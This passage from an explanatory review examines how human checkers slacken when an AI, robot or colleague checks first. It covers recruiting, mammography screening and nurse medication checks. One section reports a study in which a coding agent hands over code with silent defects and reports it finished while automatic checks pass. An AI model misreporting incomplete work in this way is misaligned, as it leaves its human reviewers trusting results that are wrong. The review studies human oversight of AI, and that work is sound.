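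One possible explanation is that the defects left for people working with the robot to find were rare. People working alone met 24 defects in every 80 images. People with the robot had none to find for themselves in the first 240 images, then five in the last 80. In visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they work alone.

The red marks may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the board. Someone who sees a mark naturally looks there first to decide whether it is right, and may then consider the whole board checked. After 240 images without a mistake, people also had good reason to trust the robot, which would make the result a case of automation complacency.

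The group with the robot differed from the group without it in all these respects at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but other versions could. If loafing is the cause, people should still miss more defects when they know the robot has inspected the boards but can't see its marks. If the rarity of defects is the cause, people working alone should miss more when researchers repair most of the defects beforehand. If the marks distract, meaningless red marks should have the same effect on people working alone on boards with the usual number of defects. Adding a group with a human partner would show whether it matters that the first checker is a machine.

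The 2016 experiment with the simulated plant gives better evidence of loafing. The automated system made no errors, so failures were equally rare in both groups, and nobody saw marks left by a partner. The groups differed in whether they believed somebody else was also checking, and the experiment measured how often they chose to open the readings.

The distinction matters when designing a real check. Promising individual feedback may do little for a checker who is trying hard to find defects that almost never appear. Hiding the first checker's marks addresses both the rarity and the distraction, because the second checker then encounters all the defects and sees no marks. However, the second checker also spends time finding most of those defects again.

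### Better advice and less effort

In Berlin, the second checker relaxed when the first proved reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied an AI's reliability directly. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to invite for an interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included test scores, so he could tell which decisions were right. Each recruiter worked with a perfect AI, a good one (right about 85% of the time), a weaker one (about 75%) or none, and knew which.

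His model explains how better advice could lead to worse decisions. Reading an application carefully costs a recruiter *C*, a fraction of the value of a correct decision, and always leads to the right one. The alternative is to follow the AI. If *P* is the chance that the candidate is good, given what the AI has indicated, reading is worth the effort only when

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

Suppose that *C* is 0.2 and that the AI is equally reliable on every application. If the AI is right 75% of the time, its 25% error rate is more than the recruiter will accept, so the recruiter reads everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, avoiding the remaining 15% of errors is not worth the effort of reading, so the recruiter follows the AI and makes those errors. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI, but the firm gets worse decisions and may not have wanted the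 recruiter to save that effort.

Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one, spent less time on the applications, and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with the weaker AI also improved over time, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

The differences in accuracy were tiny, however. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's regression table that accuracy was 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference was clearer in a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, but by his reading it only just reached significance after further adjustments. The two descriptions of the AI also differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that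 the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful about the results for time and effort.

His figures also don't fit well with the idea that the recruiters had stopped paying attention. Someone who accepted every recommendation of the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters were right about 74% of the time, so they must have overruled it fairly often, and usually wrongly. The evidence that good advice reduces effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the final decision worse. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites two more studies in which people made less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. That fits the model, since a confident prediction pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, where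 reading is no longer worth the effort.

### AI and robot teammates

The discussion so far concerns the machine's reliability. A separate question is whether people also loaf because they regard the machine as a teammate. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following machine recommendations out of reluctance to engage with them. The term covers much the same behaviour as automation complacency and automation bias, but it leaves open whether the cause is social.

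The few direct tests have mixed results. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2020 experiment in which people packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner who filled the same box. They packed as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as alone. People with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. Packing bags, like shouting, is a poor stand-in for checking because every contribution adds to the total.

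*Idle Minds* (2025) reports several experiments on people working with AI teammates. Whether they loafed depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident they were in their own knowledge. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent through three interfaces that varied how prominent the agent was. Discussants with strong preferences reported less loafing with the "roundtable" interface than with the other two, but the result was borderline. Discussants with more flexible preferences reported no difference. The study relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and the conversations contained no planted errors to find.

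Working with an AI can make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people rated their own responsibility after their team's moral failure. The average rating was 47.8 among those paired with an AI and 40.8 among those paired with another person. A plausible reason is that people can share blame more easily with a colleague than with software. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it concerns blame after the event.

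People can feel responsible without checking carefully. Those who worked with the circuit-board robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone but found fewer of the defects it had missed. In the 2016 plant experiment, people with a partner reported as much motivation as people without one but checked a quarter less. People can also misremember what they saw. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that were not there.

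### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the gap between feeling careful and finding errors when people use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software on their own. In the experiment, 36 people used an agent to complete six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect.

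The participants were therefore the last to check the work, after an agent had reported it finished and a set of checks had passed. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could not find this error by rerunning the supplied example, but they could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

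Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The researchers followed each case to see where the checking stopped.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
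| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came early, in 23 cases where people made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Asking the agent resembles getting a second opinion, but the same agent made the mistake. In five other cases, people produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

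How busy people looked was a poor guide to how well they checked. Those who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer over the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable sign of how well people checked. The circuit-board researchers may have had the same difficulty when they used mouse movements to look for lost effort.

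Seeing that the AI system could be wrong seemed to make people more careful, but the effect seemed to fade after one correct task. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

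Seeing their own results may have helped participants for longer. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded after the first round that the tasks might contain a trap. These participants seem to have learned what to check, whereas the promise of feedback in the Berlin experiment led people to check more often.

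Everyone in this experiment worked with the agent, and nobody reviewed a human colleague's code. The 39% therefore shows how often people missed silent defects after using an agent on short exercises, but not how many more they would have caught alone. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to how many they fixed.

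## Breast screening: two radiologists and an AI reader

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), and researchers can find out years later what both of them missed. European guidelines recommend this double reading because it catches more cancers, but a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can take over part of the work.

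When a mammogram looks suspicious, the programme may recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. If the two readers disagree, a pair or panel of readers usually arbitrates. German programmes call this step a consensus conference and hold it whenever either reader finds a mammogram suspicious.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. With a sensitivity of 75%, it finds 60 of the cancers, and with a specificity of 97%, it also recalls about 300 women without cancer.

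A reader who called every image normal without looking would be right about 9,920 of these women, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of vigilance. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some of these cancers grew after the screening, but others were already visible and every checker missed them.

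### Where AI fits in

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, called computer-aided detection, is older than today's AI systems and raised many more false alarms. In a British study from 2005, it placed an average of 1.59 false marks on each woman's images. At that rate, a radiologist reading the mammograms of 1,000 women would have had to dismiss about 1,590 false marks to find a handful of cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.12 false marks per woman for a recent system from Google.

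A current AI system can still serve as a marking aid. It can also sort examinations by risk, called triage, so that some get one human reader and others two. The AI can replace the first or second reader, or join both as a third. As in the laboratory, a radiologist who reads without seeing the AI's marks can't rely on them but may still make less effort because the AI will read the same images.

### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

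The strongest evidence that AI can replace part of double reading comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

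*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44.2% less screen reading. For the first 80,033 participants, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports recall rates of 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% in the control group, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

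Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers, which took longer to count, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This met the trial's requirement that AI support be no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish an improvement, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

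With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which gives a sensitivity of 80.5%. Most of the gain over the control group comes from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. A rise in sensitivity can therefore overstate the reduction in missed dangerous cancers.

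MASAI's results are still reassuring about vigilance. Interval cancers did not rise, although readings fell by 44%. If double reading was the norm before, that cut means nearly nine in ten examinations had only one human reader. A radiologist reading alone can't leave a finding to a colleague, which may have helped, but these radiologists also had a risk score and marks on the images. MASAI changed all of these together, so it can't show how carefully the radiologists looked.

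### PRAIM: what happens to images that AI calls normal

A larger German study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and recorded how long radiologists spent on each examination (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI support. The authors included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

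The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert came only after the radiologist's own decision, so nobody could use it to decide where to look first.

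Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjusting for which radiologists read each examination and how the AI had classified it. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

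Automation complacency would most likely appear in the examinations tagged normal. Radiologists read these faster, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. That could be a sensible use of time, because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. At the average of 39 seconds each, one radiologist would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all, or 84 hours for every cancer found.

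Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, but it found 20. Some radiologists may have seen the tag, looked less carefully and missed a cancer. But the AI group still sent these examinations to a consensus conference about as often as the control group did (5.2% versus 5.1%).

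The way radiologists chose their software may also explain the result. Some used AI support to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. If they also switched when an image tagged normal looked odd, the control group would have ended up with more of the cancers. Adjusting for the AI's classification would not remove this difference, because all these examinations had the same classification. Data on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to collect, should help show whether radiologists missed cancers in the faster readings.

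Even if inattention explains the whole shortfall of 16 cancers, the safety net added far more detections than that. A programme can therefore catch more cancers overall while its radiologists become less likely to find the ones that the AI misses.

### Strasbourg: does it matter who read first?

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) is a Strasbourg study of how second readers respond to a first reader's mistakes. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers, and four other radiologists acted as second readers. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI system.

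Each second reader read all 220 cases. The first reader was the AI for half of them, chosen at random, and one of the five radiologists for the rest. A separate random choice determined whether the second reader was told if the first reader was the AI or a radiologist. The first reader's marks always appeared as plain boxes, so their style would not reveal the source. The second reader could accept, delete or add marks and then made the final decision, without arbitration. The study produced 1,760 pairs of readings, counting each breast separately.

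| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 943 | 55 |

Second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors, and 193 of these corrections removed a false alarm. They found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, a net gain of seven. The second reading improved specificity much more than sensitivity.

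On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The human first readers averaged 84.3% sensitivity and 84.5% specificity, so the AI found about as many cancers but raised many more false alarms. The abstract's better figures for the AI describe the final decisions after the second reading. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

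Sossavi and colleagues then tested whether second readers responded differently to an AI's opinion than to a colleague's, adjusting for any difference in accuracy between the two. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI had read first. At that ratio, if second readers corrected half of their colleagues' errors, they would correct about 68% of the AI's.

This could mean that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague, or just that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. The analysis accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. The AI often marked harmless calcium deposits, and second readers removed 63% of its false marks on large deposits, compared with 21% of those on benign masses.

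Doubting the AI also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers it had found, whereas they dismissed none found by a human first reader. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Assuming that the AI read first for about half of the breasts with cancer, keeping those 13 findings would have raised AI-first sensitivity to about 92%. Second readers agreed with a human first reader in 93% of cases and with the AI in 80%.

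Telling second readers whether the first reader was a human or an AI raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages correspond to 60 and 84 of 440 cases, so they appear to be shares of all cases, not of the first reader's errors. The abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was an AI. But the comparison in the results also includes cases where second readers were told the first reader was human, so it can't show that the AI label made the difference.

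Disclosure may have helped because each second reader had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before the study, which they could use only if they knew that the marks came from an AI. But disclosure did not reduce the number of correct findings they dismissed. Second readers dismissed seven of the 13 cancers with disclosure and six without.

The experiment can't show whether having a first reader made the second readers less careful, because the second readers always saw the first reader's marks. Cancer was also far more common than in a real programme, which may have kept the readers alert. The first readers' published specificities imply about 306 false alarms, but the table lists 394, so small differences deserve little weight.

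### When arbitrators overrule the AI

In Strasbourg, one radiologist could overrule the AI, but in the British National Health Service (NHS) an arbitration panel usually makes that decision. Warren and colleagues tested this step with records from two screening centres in London. Of the 50,000 women they selected, 45,602 had usable data. For each woman, they compared the original two human readers with the first of those readers paired with Google's AI system. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. Google built the system, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

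The researchers knew which women had developed cancer during the following 39 months, so they could count cancers found at the initial screening, interval cancers, and cancers found at the next screening round three years later. The table shows the share of women recalled. Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader recalled her.

| Women | Two human readers: before → after arbitration | Human and AI: before → after arbitration |
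|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancer found at next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| No cancer | 8.7% → 3.5% | 11.8% → 3.2% |

The first row favours the human pair because it includes only cancers that the original readers found. Any benefit from the AI should appear in the next two rows, where it more than doubled the share of later cancers that at least one reader flagged. Arbitration removed almost all of that advantage. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a non-inferior result that did not amount to earlier detection.

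Studies that simulate the final decision may not predict what happens when people make it. A companion study of the same system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When people arbitrated, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

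Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. Arbitrators also overruled the AI on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it flagged for recall. The published detection rates imply that the AI flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, so the arbitrators rejected roughly three-quarters of those. For cancers found at the original screening, they rejected only about 4% of the AI's correct recalls. They could recognise the cancers that earlier readers had also recognised, but on the later ones they did little better than rejecting AI recalls at random.

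The arbitrators were not necessarily careless. The researchers knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a radiologist could correctly reject the mark even though the woman had cancer. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these look more like real missed opportunities. The arbitrators could often compare the images with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse, and may have rejected a mark because nothing seemed to have changed. Only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before, and by the end most said that they "somewhat trusted" it.

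Consensus panels in Stockholm also treated AI flags more sceptically than those from a single radiologist. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with about 55,000 women, used AI as a third reader next to two radiologists. According to DOTmed, the panels recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the recalls started by the AI were more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. The panels may have discounted the AI too heavily, or the difference may reflect their stricter standard for AI flags, since a panel that accepts only the most convincing flags will be right more often about those it accepts.

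In the NHS study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate a saving of about 40% in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But the AI could not process 8.7% of the women's images, which would still need two human readers.

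These savings depend on the remaining human reader staying as careful as before. The first readings in the study were historical, so those radiologists could not have been relying on an AI to check the same images. The study measured how arbitrators use an AI's opinion, but it did not test how a first reader would behave after years of working with one.

### AI as a blinded third reader

Adding AI to the two radiologists avoids the risk that comes with removing one of them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this approach, in which AI flagged cases for another look after normal double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) brought the AI's flags into the consensus conference, in a study of 15,356 women at six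 German sites. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any case that either of them or the AI flagged went to the conference.

The three readers together found 115 cancers, ten more than the two radiologists had flagged. To find those ten, the programme discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 women instead of 689, or 86 more discussions and about 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. Nine of the ten were invasive, all with features typical of slow-growing tumours, so some might never have caused harm.

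The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, a more aggressive type. An average radiologist found 76.5% of the 115 cancers and the AI found 88.7%, but two radiologists together found 91.3%. If the two had missed cancers independently, they would have found about 94.5%, so their misses were probably somewhat correlated. All of these percentages are somewhat too high, because the follow-up was too short to reveal cancers that all three readers missed.

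The two radiologists were blinded to the AI's marks during their first readings, but they knew an AI would also read the images. They saw its results at every consensus conference and could learn what it usually caught. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced later readings. The radiologists found 105 cancers, but they might have found a different number without the AI. If they had relaxed and missed three cancers they would normally have caught, and the AI had flagged all three, the study would have counted those three as a benefit of adding AI.

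A trial could test for diffusion of responsibility by randomly choosing which examinations an AI will also read, telling the radiologists beforehand which ones those are, and comparing how many cancers they flag in each group before any AI result appears.

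## Two-nurse medication checks

Nurses usually double-check a medicine together, shortly before one of them gives it to the patient, whereas radiologists can read the same mammograms in separate rooms. Hospitals require this second check mainly where a mistake could do serious harm. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required it for injected chemotherapy, 85% for intravenous medicines and 83% for children's doses.

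### Independent and announced checks

Nurses compare the medicine with the prescription, often by checking the "five rights": patient, drug, dose, route and time. In an independent check, the first nurse tells the second nothing about the dose. The second nurse reads the original prescription, works out the dose and only then looks at what the first has prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for example by saying "morphine, three milligrams" while holding up the syringe.

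Suppose the first nurse misreads a prescription for 0.3 ml and draws up 3 ml. A second nurse who starts from the prescription will probably notice the error, but one who hears "three millilitres" and then looks at the syringe may agree because the two match. In the earlier formula, announcing the answer raises *r*, the correlation between the nurses' misses, so the second nurse adds little even if she tries hard.

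### Error rates with one nurse and with two

In a trial published in 1992, Kruse and others compared medication checks by one person and by two on three Australian wards for elderly patients. Two wards switched between one checker and two, in opposite orders, while the third always used two. Across 129,234 doses of oral, inhaled and skin medicines, they counted 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one.

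That is a reduction of 29%, but only one fewer error in about 1,160 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that the trial's investigators questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. They also estimated that using one checker would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. At that rate, preventing one error takes about 20 hours, and most medication errors do no harm.

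The trial probably undercounted errors, however, because it relied on patients' charts and voluntary staff reports. If these sources included only a fraction of the errors, the second checker may have prevented many more than the trial recorded.

A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. A trial of insulin injections counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports where two nurses checked and from medical records where one did, which probably made double-checking look better than it was.

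The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. A shortage of good studies is a poor reason to conclude that the check doesn't work.

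Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) collected much better data for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded how they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how many nurses had checked each dose then compared these records with the patients' charts. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for doses given at the wrong time.

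Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and told nurses not to share details of the medicine beforehand. Nurses independently checked only 36 of these doses (1.0%). For 92.5%, two nurses did the check, but one gave the other nurse information about what to expect. For the remaining 6.5%, the second check was incomplete or missing.

| Second check | Errors per 100 doses, one nurse or incomplete second check | Errors per 100 doses, two nurses |
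|---|---|---|
| Required by policy | 71 (231 doses) | 72 (3,332 doses) |
| Optional | 37 (1,161 doses) | 29 (416 doses) |

Where policy required a second check, it made no visible difference to the error rate. It took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. After adjustment for the patient, the nurse and the circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with two nurses. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. The comparison group is small and unusual because it consists of doses for which nurses skipped the required check. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to tell whether independent checks work.

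When a second check was optional, nurses who chose one made fewer errors, particularly in the dose. Those with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure. A nurse who asks about a particular doubt gives her colleague something specific to examine, which a routine check does not. But the comparison was not randomised, and nurses may have asked for help when they were being careful anyway.

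The same problem affects a more favourable result from two Brazilian intensive care units. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) found missed doses on 11 of 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked and on 27 of 192 that they had not. The rate was about 70% lower with double-checking, although the paper reports the reduction as 30%. A nurse who was too busy to give a dose may also have been too busy to arrange a second check, so workload could explain both.

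### A trial of independent checking

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, describes a trial in which 82 nurses worked in pairs in 41 simulations. Each pair gave medicines with planted errors, with either one nurse checking or both checking independently, in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks 77.7%.

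If both nurses had checked as well as one did alone and missed errors independently, they would have caught about 89% of errors. The second nurse therefore added only about half the gain expected under those assumptions. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The benefit of double-checking came entirely from nurses with at least five years' experience, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% with a single check to 82.5% with a double check. Among less experienced nurses, the rate was 73.0% with a single check and 67.0% with a double check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which implies that they caught roughly 58% of errors in that role.

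This is the most direct evidence of social loafing on this task. Both roles involve the same work, but the first checker knows someone else will check afterwards. This fits Varian's model of people acting in turn. Inexperienced nurses may also have felt hurried or nervous with a colleague waiting. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and others, some second nurses rushed the first nurse or wrongly reassured her when she voiced a concern.

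### Lack of time, announced answers and diffused responsibility

A second check can fail because nobody has time to do it properly, because the first nurse announces the answer, or because each nurse relies on the other. Studies of nurses' behaviour give the most evidence about time and staffing. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse all made the check less likely. In one British survey of 48 children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said a second nurse was not always available.

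A neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia tried to improve its medication practice with lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure. A second nurse checked 79% of dose calculations before this and 5% a year later, although several other steps had improved. The main reasons given were that no second nurse was available and that nurses were reluctant to interrupt busy colleagues.

An American hospital had more success with second checks of the settings on infusion pumps, which deliver a medicine at a fixed rate. It added the check to the pause staff already took before a procedure, changed the electronic record to match, and gave staff regular feedback. The share of pump settings that two people verified rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four errors before the medicine reached a patient.

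Some nurses skip the check because they think it is unnecessary. In Dutch interviews, nurses said they were less likely to ask for one when they knew the medicine well or thought the risk was low. This resembles the risk threshold in the queueing model of AI drafts. Junior nurses in New Zealand also hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

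Lack of time explains missing checks better than it explains the Sydney results, where two nurses nearly always did the check and errors were just as common. A more likely reason there is that one nurse announced the answer to the other, though a rushed nurse may do this to save time.

In a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital, pairs of staff did double checks badly even though both people were in the room and had no other patients to look after. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) reports on 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants or physicians who were asked to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. Their department required an independent double check for opioids. Assessors recorded whether each pair completed seven items, which included checking each of the five rights, reading from the original prescription and speaking aloud. The median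 pair completed one.

Almost half the pairs (48%) double-checked the dose, but only 24% double-checked the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route. Pairs also missed many of the planted errors. Only 60% noticed that the wristband details differed from those in the medical record, and 55% noticed a recorded allergy to opioids.

The cabinet also lacked the prescribed morphine solution, and 45% of pairs did not notice that they had the wrong strength or form. Checking the volume alone would not reveal this error. The prescription was for 0.3 ml of a solution containing 10 mg per ml, and the same volume of the weaker oral solution in the cabinet would have contained a tenth of the dose.

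Both members of each pair worked on the preparation at the same time. Hannou and colleagues acknowledge that this made a truly independent check difficult, though they say it mirrors real practice. Some participants may not have known the procedure well, since only 22% rated their knowledge as high beforehand. Nobody did the exercise alone, so the results can't show whether having a partner made people less careful.

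Zhao and colleagues mention diffused responsibility as background, but it is not among the factors they found in the 14 studies of why nurses skip checks. This is only weak evidence that it plays no role, because many of those studies relied on nurses' own explanations. People may not notice such an effect on themselves, just as the students who heard the seizure didn't notice that the presence of others had influenced them.

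Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 nurses in Swiss cancer departments about double-checking. About half (49%) agreed that it shares responsibility. Thirty percent said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, and 15% said they sometimes did so themselves. Yet 94% were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their unit practised it.

The 2026 trial separates diffused responsibility from the other explanations better than any survey can. A second nurse was always present and the procedure called for independent checks, but less experienced nurses still caught fewer errors when they went first. More staff or stricter silence would not have solved that problem, but making each nurse's misses visible might, as the promise of individual feedback did in Berlin. Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital where nurses strongly opposed switching to single checks but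 said a year and a half after the switch that checking alone made them feel more accountable.

### What bar-code scanning takes over

Bar-code scanning automates part of the second check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and software compares both with the electronic record. It can confirm the patient and the drug, show whether a dose is due, and warn of a mismatch. In a Dutch study that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, such systems completed five of the seven checking steps. Hannou and colleagues add that scanning can flag recorded allergies and expired medicines, both of which many of their participants missed.

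The bar code on a bottle identifies its contents but does not show how much a nurse draws up, whether she injects a medicine meant to be swallowed, or what rate she sets on a pump. The software also compares the medicine with the prescription as entered. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions warns that bar-code systems are only as good as the data in them. If the prescription is wrong, a matching scan can make the mistake look safe, as in a 2013 overdose that passed every check.

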